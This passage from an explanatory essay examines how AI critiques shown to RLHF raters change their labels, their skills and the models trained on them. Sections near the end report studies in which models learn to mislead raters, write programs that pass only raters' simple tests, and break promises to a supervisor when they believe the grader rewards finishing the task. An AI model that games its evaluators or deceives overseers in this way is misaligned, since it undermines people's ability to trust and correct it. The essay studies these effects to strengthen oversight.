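The rise from 55% to 70% has a favourable explanation. Raters who had been comparing facts may have read that B ignores the user's disappointment and realised that they would want some sympathy themselves. In that case, the critique helped them express something they already valued. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by reflecting on values they have not yet put into words. It cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about trade-offs made their stated preferences more stable.

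The less favourable explanation is that raters took their criterion from the critique. On this account, they needed some standard, used the one the critique mentioned, and would have accepted precision just as readily. The fall to 40% in the other group supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone can sincerely value both qualities and give more weight to whichever one they have just been reminded of.

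More reflection doesn't always lead to a better choice. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed with the experts less than the other students did. Experts can't settle what a student ought to enjoy, but the result shows that looking for reasons can change a preference. A labelling task should therefore ask raters to explain a choice only after they have made it.

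Asking raters whether they endorse the critique's criterion isn't enough, because Wu's participants readily defended responses that had been swapped for the ones they chose. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

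Having raters label the pair again later, without the critique, gives better evidence. Suppose that after two weeks the unaided group again prefers A 55% of the time, while the tone group falls from 70% to 57%. Most of the effect then lasted only while the critique was in front of raters or fresh in their minds. If the tone group stays at 68%, the effect has persisted. The unaided group has to repeat the task too, because many people change such labels without seeing a critique.

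However, delayed labels measure only how long an effect lasts, and the reason for it remains uncertain. A change can last without the rater endorsing it, because raters may remember their earlier answer and want to be consistent, or the critique may have given them a lasting habit of judging by tone. A change the critique didn't impose can also fade, since raters can forget a consideration they would still accept if reminded of it.

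The company can also use opposed critiques to test whether reading order affects labels. It shows both critiques to two new groups. One group reads the tone critique first, and the other reads the precision critique first. If 62% of the first group and 48% of the second prefer A, the 14-point difference comes from order alone, because both groups have read the same text. Each critique sways more raters when it comes first, an effect called anchoring. If the order makes no difference, raters have probably weighed the two points against each other.

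Even then, the result depends on the critiques. If 65% of raters prefer A after reading both critiques, they may care more about warmth once they have considered each quality, or the tone critique may be more vivid. Having several people or models write each critique would help distinguish these explanations. Raters who keep their first choice after reading the opposing critique may have a firm preference or may be reluctant to change an answer. Those who switch may be suggestible or may have been nearly undecided. Raters may also overlook a quality that the company didn't think to include in either critique.

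### Keeping the disagreement in the data

When 55% of raters prefer the warm reply and 45% the precise one, the split is useful information about what different users may want. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes this point about contested tasks such as identifying hate speech, where replacing human raters with language models tends to raise agreement and can hide real differences of opinion. Showing all raters the same critique may also hide some of these differences. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the warm reply leads by 0.20 in the unaided labels and by 0.85 after the tone critique, while the precise reply leads by 0.41 after the precision critique. A reward model trained on either set of assisted labels would learn a clearer preference than the unaided raters expressed.

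Someone has to decide how much warmth should count, and a company can do so openly in its guidelines. If the guidelines say that replies to upset users must acknowledge their feelings before giving advice, A becomes the reference label for the driving-test pair. A critique that reminds raters of the rule then helps them apply it, and the company can calculate $q_1$ and $q_0$ again. Those figures measure how well raters follow the company's rule, which other people may reasonably reject.

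Where the guidelines leave the choice to the rater, the unaided label is safer to use for training. Raters can still see evidence about factual claims, such as the official waiting period for a new test. The company should store every rater's label instead of only the majority's, so that a 55–45 split doesn't look the same as a 95–5 split. If it also collects assisted labels, it should store them separately, each with its critique, because the label can't be interpreted without knowing which quality the critique stressed.

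## How repeated assistance changes the raters

Storing each critique with its label shows what the rater read about that pair, but not how months of earlier critiques have changed the rater's judgment. Suppose a critic for Python code reliably flags crashes on empty lists but never flags functions that reorder the user's data. After two months, the company turns the critic off and gives its raters the median pair.

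One rater has learned from the critiques to run code on awkward inputs and print the results, and so catches the problem with `readings.sort()`. Another has learned to judge code by whether it checks for an empty list, and chooses Response B because it is the only one that does. A third has grown used to being given a list of faults instead of looking for them, and so skims both functions and picks the one that looks better.

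With repeated assistance, one rater may learn the task, another may learn the assistant's standards, and a third may lose practice at finding faults. Their labels may look similar while they use the critic, but each effect should change their unaided accuracy differently, compared with before they used it.

| Effect | Pairs the assistant usually gets right | Pairs it usually gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
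| Raters learn the task | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Raters learn the assistant's standards | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Raters lose practice | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |

One rater can show all three effects, and they may partly cancel out in an overall average.

### Practised raters and the same displays

The fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* followed one pool of paid raters through three waves of work, using questions with a right answer rather than preference pairs. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in the third. On the 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence, unaided accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third.

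As the raters improved, evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and the display with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score lowered accuracy on those 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% ($p = 0.004$). The assistant was right on only 60.5% of them, so following it would reduce the accuracy of a rater who is right 74% of the time more than that of one who is right 67% of the time.

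The study can't show why the raters improved, because the researchers did not assign practice at random. They opened the third wave to the whole pool, including people who had worked with the assistant, people who had worked without it and people who had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. How much majority votes improved is unclear, because the paper gives two figures for their accuracy in the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%. In the third wave it was 85.8%. If the higher first-wave figure is right, the raters' gains came mostly from making fewer scattered mistakes, which voting would have cancelled anyway.

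A company can still learn from this that the results of a display trial go out of date. When the researchers combined third-wave majority labels with the assistant's confident verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. A company that had started showing raters evidence after the second wave would by then be paying for extra reading time with almost no gain in accuracy.

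### Errors that outlast the assistant

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its recommendations. In one experiment, 199 people classified simulated tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. Half of them saw recommendations from a fictitious AI on the first 60 samples. The recommendations were right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten samples with 40% dark cells. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

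People misclassified 35% of the samples with 40% dark cells when they had the AI's advice. After the advice stopped, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Samples with 60% dark cells were just as evenly mixed, but the AI had always classified them correctly. On these samples, people who had previously had the advice misclassified 2%, compared with 3% for people who had never had it. Carelessness or lack of practice should have raised errors on both kinds of sample, so the people who had used the AI had probably learned its rule. Vicente and Matute think they may also have been slow to start looking carefully again.

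The last 25 samples included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions did not say how to classify. Former AI users put 58% of these in the category that matched the AI's bias, compared with 43% for the other participants. These five samples are the part of the experiment most like labelling a close pair of responses, where a standard the rater had learned could decide the choice and no reference label would reveal it. The rest of the task is very different from preference labelling, because a simple visual rule gave the right answer.

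Neither noticing the AI's errors nor practising alone first did much to protect people from them. In the same experiment, 58% of the people helped by the AI said they had detected mistakes in its advice. In a further experiment, one group classified 40 samples alone before getting the AI's help. Their error rate on the affected samples rose from 7% to 37% when the help began. The error rate of the group that started with the AI's help did not change significantly when the help ended (37% to 33%).

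Warnings work better, but they don't eliminate carried-over errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong later misclassified 7% of the affected samples when working alone, compared with 19% for students who had read nothing about errors. That difference was not statistically significant, but a general warning did reduce carried-over errors in a second experiment. In a third, people who had used the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone throughout.

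Carry-over also occurs when people answer before they see the AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people 12 faces at a time for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad and half happy. Each person answered, saw the answer of an AI that labeled about 65% of the sets "sad", and could then revise. Before the participants saw any AI answers, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 sets with the AI, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift.

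These snap judgments of faces resemble preference labelling less than fact-checking does, but the steps come in the same order as in the two-label protocol described earlier. Raters in that protocol give their first label before seeing the critique for that pair, but the hundreds of critiques they have already read can still influence it. After months of assisted work, a company can't treat first labels as if they came from raters who had never read the AI's critiques.

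Raters may not notice the change. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what share of moving dots were heading right, alongside either an accurate algorithm or one that guessed too high. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although both had shifted their judgments equally.

### Losing the habit of looking

People can also get worse at a task without copying anyone's mistakes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on fraction problems or reading questions. Some had a chatbot that had been given the solutions. After about ten minutes the chatbot was removed without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do alone. The table compares the two groups on those three problems.

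| Trial | Solved: had AI / never had it | Skipped: had AI / never had it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are significant except the difference in skipping in the second trial. The first trial probably exaggerates the harm because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, who could pass by copying its answers. The second trial instead used a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved was six points rather than 17.

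The harm in the second trial was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints are safer.

The participants had to work out answers rather than judge someone else's, and their pay did not depend on being correct. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect would last until the next day. Of the kinds of help a labelling task can show a rater, a verdict alone is most like the answers this chatbot gave. Evidence is more like a hint, because it leaves more of the work to the rater. The skipping suggests that raters who lose a critic may start choosing "cannot tell" on pairs they could have settled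 with a few minutes' work, which a company can watch for.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

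Missing fakes is much like missing faults in a response, so this task is closer to labelling than solving fractions is, though people judged one item at a time and each item had a right answer. The evidence of lost skill is weaker than the 15.3-point drop suggests. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not significant. Much of the decline may therefore have come from tiredness or from a brief dependence that wore off between sessions. The study also had no group that never used the chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline. In an earlier single-session study by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% on new items without it, so those people had neither gained nor lost any skill.

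### Critiques that teach

Good critiques could still make raters better at working alone, for example if a rater learns from one what `sort()` does. In Glickman and Sharot's dot task, working with the accurate algorithm cut the average error in people's own first estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it. However, the algorithm was always right, so seeing its estimates in effect gave people feedback after every answer.

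The strongest evidence that AI help can teach people comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 628 people read descriptions of fictitious characters and chose the best of seven exercises for each one. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of several kinds of help, then five more alone. One kind of help gave the AI's choice and explained why it was better than the exercise most people would wrongly pick. For example, if people tended to choose pilates for someone who wanted to lose weight, the explanation could point out that running gives the heart more of a workout.

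People who had read these explanations got 47% of the final tasks right, compared with 32% for people who had never had help, after adjusting for starting scores. They also learned significantly more than people whose explanations only justified the AI's choice. The AI was right on about 71% of the tasks, so people can learn from an assistant that makes mistakes. The experiment took place in one sitting, and Buçinca and colleagues leave open whether the improvement lasts.

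Choosing an exercise to suit someone's goals and tastes is closer to preference labelling than any other task in this section. But the right answers came from a formula fitted to one expert's choices, and when the AI was correct, it used the same formula. Learning the task therefore largely meant learning the AI's standards. When raters compare two replies that differ in warmth and precision, the same kind of explanation could teach them to weigh those qualities in a way that many users don't share.

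A critique for the median pair could follow the same pattern. It might say that B looks more complete because it handles empty lists, but that `readings.sort()` reorders the user's data while `sorted(readings)` makes a copy. This would address a rater's likely reason for choosing B and give a fact the rater can check and reuse. The explanations in the exercise study always came with a recommendation, so it is unknown whether they would teach as much without one.

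### Unaided blocks and a never-assisted group

A company can find out which effects its own critic has by randomly dividing new raters into two groups, one that works with critiques and one that never sees them. Both groups get the same training, guidelines and pay. Both also label blocks of pairs without critiques before the assisted work begins, every week or two while it continues, and after it ends.

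As in the earlier trials, every pair needs a reference label and a hidden critique. The company uses those trials to identify the critic's typical errors, such as missing changes to the user's data, and includes enough pairs with these errors to score them separately. It assigns pairs to blocks at random so that later blocks aren't harder, and it doesn't tell raters the right answers, because doing so would teach them. Some blocks should come at the start of a day and others straight after assisted work, because Rani's participants did worse straight after assisted work. A last block two weeks after the critiques stop would show whether any change persists.

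In an invented example, the critic is right on 80% of the pairs, and the table shows unaided accuracy before and after two months.

| Pairs | Never assisted | Assisted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critic usually right | 72% → 76% | 72% → 84% |
| Critic usually wrong | 60% → 64% | 60% → 52% |
| **All** | **69.6% → 73.6%** | **69.6% → 77.6%** |

The assisted raters gained eight points overall, but the never-assisted group shows that four of those would have come from ordinary practice. On pairs that the critic typically gets wrong, the assisted raters ended up 12 points behind the never-assisted group, so they had learned the critic's errors along with its standards. If the critic had taught them the task, they would have outperformed the never-assisted group on these pairs as well as the others.

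A moderate number of raters is enough to measure a gap of that size. If raters' true accuracies typically differ from the average by ten points, 40 raters in each group, each judging 50 of the critic's typical errors, would give a margin of error of about five points. Adding raters would reduce that margin more than adding pairs, because much of the uncertainty comes from differences between people. The company should also report how many raters leave each group, since unequal dropout could distort the comparison, as it did in Liu's first trial.

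The blocks can also include pairs with no reference label. For these pairs, the company measures how often each group chooses the response that the hidden critic favours. If both groups start at 55% and the assisted group rises to 68% while the other stays at 55%, the critic has changed what the assisted raters prefer, but the measurement doesn't show whether their judgments are better or worse.

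The right response depends on which effect appears. If raters have learned the task, the company can stop providing critiques for the kinds of pairs they now judge well alone. If they have absorbed the critic's errors, they need to see corrected examples of those errors. The labels they gave without a critique may also be affected, which could in turn affect any model trained on them. If they have lost practice, they need more unaided work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating people who supervise AI agents and protecting time for them to use their own skills. They base this on automation research and did not test a schedule, so a company would have to find out for itself how much unaided work is enough.

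The never-assisted group should continue after the trial and be exempt from any rotation. Its members will miss faults that a critic would have caught, so their labels may be less accurate on average. But once every rater has worked with the critic, the company can no longer tell changes in its raters' judgment from changes in the responses they judge. The group also needs protection from indirect exposure, such as through a chatbot that raters consult on their own or guidelines that quote the critic.

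## Training models on labels made with critiques

A critic's influence on raters starts to affect users once a company trains a model on the raters' labels. For example, if the Python critic never points out when a function reorders the user's data, raters keep choosing such functions, and training makes the chatbot write more of them. These errors are harder to remove than errors raters make on their own, because a critique can lead many raters to make the same mistake on the same pair.

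### Why more raters don't remove shared errors

Suppose three raters label each pair, each is wrong 25% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

$$3(0.25)^2(0.75) + (0.25)^3 = 15.6\%$$

Now suppose each rater is still wrong 25% of the time, but 15 of those 25 points come from a misleading critique that persuades everyone who reads it. On the remaining 85% of pairs, raters make independent mistakes at a rate of 10/85, or 11.8%, and the majority is wrong 3.8% of the time. The overall error rate is

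$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.038 \approx 18.3\%$$

| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 15 points shared |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 15.2% |

Adding raters never brings the error rate in the last column below 15%. A critic can therefore make every rater more accurate without improving the majority vote. If it cuts each rater's error rate from 25% to 20%, but all raters are wrong together on 15% of comparisons, a majority of three is wrong 15.8% of the time, about the same as without the critic. With five raters, the majority is wrong more often with the critic (15.2%) than without it (10.4%).

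In practice, unaided raters share errors too. If most of them overlook what `sort()` does, a critique that points it out removes a shared error. The company can find out which effect is larger by counting how often all three raters are wrong on pairs with reference labels. This would happen on 1.6% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 15.1% in the example with shared errors.

Many companies collect only one label per pair, so they can't take a majority vote among raters. Careless mistakes still average out over similar pairs, but a critic's mistakes don't if the critic is wrong about every pair of a certain kind. Showing different raters critiques from different critics would help, as long as those critics don't make the same errors.

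### What training rewards when a critic helps

Using a critic also changes which faults training rewards. Suppose that before training, 60% of a model's functions are sound, 30% have a fault that the critic reports, and 10% have a fault that both the critic and the rater miss. The faulty functions are more polished, so they score 0.5 higher than sound ones on the Bradley–Terry scale if the rater overlooks the fault. If the critic reports the fault, they score 2 lower than sound ones. The table applies the idealised training rule described at the start, with $\beta = 3$.

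| Kind of function | Before training | After training on unaided labels | After training on assisted labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sound | 60% | 25% | 57% |
| Fault that the critic reports | 30% | 56% | under 1% |
| Fault that critic and rater both miss | 10% | 19% | 43% |

The critic is worth using here, because the model trained with it writes more than twice as many sound functions as the one trained without it. But the share of functions with hidden faults has grown from 10% to 43%, and raters who use the same critic to check the new model would find almost nothing wrong. This growth comes mainly from the extra polish of these functions, which makes them score higher than sound ones. If they scored the same, their share would rise only to about 14%.

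The critic faces similar pressure if the company trains it on raters' approval. Raters who can run the code will mark down a critique that invents a bug, but those who can't may prefer whichever critique sounds more expert. Training will then favour that style whether or not the critiques are accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes AI-written critiques as a natural way to help raters but notes that raters may be unable to judge whether a critique is accurate. It suggests having another model criticise the critique.

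Planted bugs gave CriticGPT some protection against raters' biases. But it started from the same saved model as ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues trained its reward model on ChatGPT's data as well as on comparisons of critiques. Anything raters tended to like or overlook in chatbot responses could therefore have influenced which critiques scored well.

### Evidence that models learn to satisfy whoever scores them

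The best-known evidence that training can make people easier to fool comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which Wen and colleagues had raters judge whether answers and programs were correct. In the question-answering version, the model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it, so its output resembled an assistant's verdict with reasoning. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences and once with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments.

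| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this weakness, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's own tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but the rater could easily see its error.

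*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, concludes that major bugs may explain much of the effect in the question-answering results. The training code cut off each story after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000, and the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained therefore usually had to guess, and could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also truncated about 30% of the programming problems.

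Wen's team replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model trained on people's judgments to imitate raters without time to read it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is relevant when a scorer can't check the source. For example, a rater who reads a critique of a summary of a 300-page contract, but has no time to read the contract, is in much the same position as that reward model.

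A model may also change its behaviour according to what it believes its scorer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader, an automated program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, these two preferences are swapped.

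Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only with an editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned would earn a reward.

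The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports the same trend for choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model became more inclined to follow the grader's preferences during training, while the way it resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. The trend was weaker on some tests, and all the evidence for it comes from a single training run. The method also assumes that the invented documents change only the intended beliefs.

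If a chatbot came to treat the rater and critic as its grader, it might avoid faults only where it expected the critic to look. Neither study tests this, because neither team trained a model on labels made with AI help. Wen's raters had no critic, and Højmark's team wrote their documents about an automated code grader, not about people who read critiques. Their results therefore can't show whether a critic would reduce these problems or shift them to faults that the critic misses.

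### Could a critic make deception harder?

There is a good argument that a critic trained on planted faults would reduce the faults that models hide from raters. A model gains by hiding a fault only if the rater misses it, so it gains nothing once the critic points the fault out. CriticGPT's training also became harder over time, because contractors had to plant bugs that could get past a critic, and McAleese's team updated that critic twice.

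Wen's study offers some indirect support for this argument. When the researchers rewarded models for correctness instead of approval, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Training on labels that critiques have made more accurate should improve models in the same ways.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more directly whether a critic stops a judge from approving wrong answers. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic that was free to agree or disagree cut approvals of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judges rejected correct solutions about as often as they did without the critic.

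In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions less often after reading its critiques. The judges were all language models, and the team did not train any models on their labels. Still, the result suggests that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge keeps checking solutions. The over-reliance described in earlier sections shows that human raters often don't keep checking.

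None of this evidence covers what happens after training, when the model's responses contain different faults. In the invented example, the critic reports 75% of the faults before training and almost none afterwards, although the critic has not changed. Testing the critic on planted bugs won't reveal this drop if people keep planting the same kinds. A company that wants lasting protection must regularly have experts search the newly trained model's responses for faults, and retrain the critic on the ones it missed.

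### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to train one model on assisted labels and another on unaided labels for the same pairs, then compare them. Nobody appears to have published such a test. McAleese and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as the ideal evaluation of a critic, but found it too expensive. They assumed instead that models turn out better when raters catch more bugs. They also warned that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels and so make training worse.

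The closest published experiment, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested the labels only on reward models. The same people labelled preference pairs under three sets of conditions, and the developers measured how much each set of labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score from a baseline of 71.0. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and responses added 0.4 points. Labels from raters who also saw AI-written notes, including guidelines for judging that particular pair, added 1.1. When raters could also use search engines and AI assistants under a strict protocol, their labels added 3.2.

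Each condition used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The extra 0.7 points from the notes could therefore easily come from the choice of pairs, but the full protocol's lead is too large for that. None of the three groups saw critiques as such, and it isn't clear how much of the full protocol's lead came from AI help, because its raters also had to look up facts and have an assistant run code.

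Some evidence also suggests that what raters learn can affect the behaviour of a system trained on their labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* taught people to compare paths in a simple grid world by a particular rule, then learned a reward function from their choices. The reward function led to near-optimal behaviour more often when people had been taught to judge how far each path fell short of the best possible one than when they had no such lesson. Behaviour was comparatively poor when they had been taught to add up the rewards along each path. A critic that repeatedly stresses one standard could similarly improve or worsen the behaviour of a model trained on the labels.

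A large laboratory may be able to afford the comparison. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two chat assistants trained with different reward models, one built from production-quality human labels and the other from labels that a Claude model generated without human supervision. Each assistant went through 250,000 training episodes. Their average scores were about equal, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The same design would work with assisted and unaided human labels, but people would have to judge the final responses, because the reward model that judged them in this study could share the labels' biases.

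A company running this experiment should add a third model, trained on the critic's verdicts alone. If the model trained on assisted labels is no better than the third model, the raters are contributing little. A cheaper version would train only the three reward models, use each to pick the best of many responses from the existing chatbot, and have experts compare the picks.

### What laboratories have disclosed

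Outsiders can rarely tell whether the raters whose labels trained a model had AI help. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the RLHF process and says that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes its raters' tools in unusual detail. The protocol lets raters use general AI assistants and specialised models for mathematics or code, but they may not leave the decision to a model. The developers still call the result "human annotation", so when a dataset is described as human-labelled, readers can't assume that the raters worked without AI help.

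No laboratory appears to have disclosed what share of its preference labels raters made with a critique on screen. OpenAI tried critiques on real training material in its 2024 CriticGPT experiments, which had some contractors review responses from ChatGPT's training data. The contractors came from the group that labelled that data. The experiments don't show how many labels OpenAI later collected with critiques. Google DeepMind's 2025 report discusses critiques as an approach to safety, but this doesn't establish that Google's own raters use them.

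*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) warns that reward models can pick up accidental patterns in the labels and unintended biases such as sycophancy. Its method turns a reward model into a readable list of criteria. A company could apply it to two reward models, one trained on labels made with critiques and one on labels made without them, and look for criteria that appear only in the first or rank far higher there. If "checks for empty lists" is one of them, the critic is a likely source.

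### Records and checks

With every assisted label, the company should store the critique, the critic's version and settings, and how long the rater had been working with critics. The version matters because critics change during a project. If the company later discovers that one version often invented bugs in database code, it can relabel the affected pairs instead of discarding months of work.

The company should also have raters label a random share of pairs without help and keep those labels out of training. A reward model tested only on assisted labels can score well by reproducing the critic's preferences. If it matches 80% of new assisted labels but only 68% of unaided ones on comparable pairs, it has probably learned something from the critiques. The company needs reference labels to find out whether that is a useful fact about `sort()` or a bias.

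A small set of trusted labels might also help correct a large biased set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops a way to train on many AI-generated labels together with a few good human ones. But in one of its tests, the researchers created the bad labels by flipping 40% of the correct ones at random. Random flips resemble careless mistakes more than the errors labelers share when they rely on the same critic, so that test doesn't show how well the method would handle a misleading critic.

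The critic should come from a different model family than the chatbot it criticises, because related models may miss the same faults. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) similarly separates the models that generate responses from the AI judges that score them. Models from different families can still miss the same faults if they learned from similar data. The company can check for this by planting faults and counting how many both the chatbot's own model and the outside critic miss.

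People who did not see the critic's output should score the trained model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a simple format for this. Three non-expert raters saw only the user's request and two anonymous responses in random order, one from the trained model and one from the model before training. A company can have its never-assisted group make these comparisons.

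Suppose raters with the critic prefer the new model's responses 70% of the time, and raters who have never used it prefer them 55% of the time. The critic may be revealing real improvements that unaided raters overlook, or the model may have learned to write responses that draw favorable critiques. On tasks with a right answer, experts can find out which by counting serious faults in both models' responses without seeing any critiques. They should search hardest for the kinds of fault the critic seldom reports, because training is most likely to have increased those.
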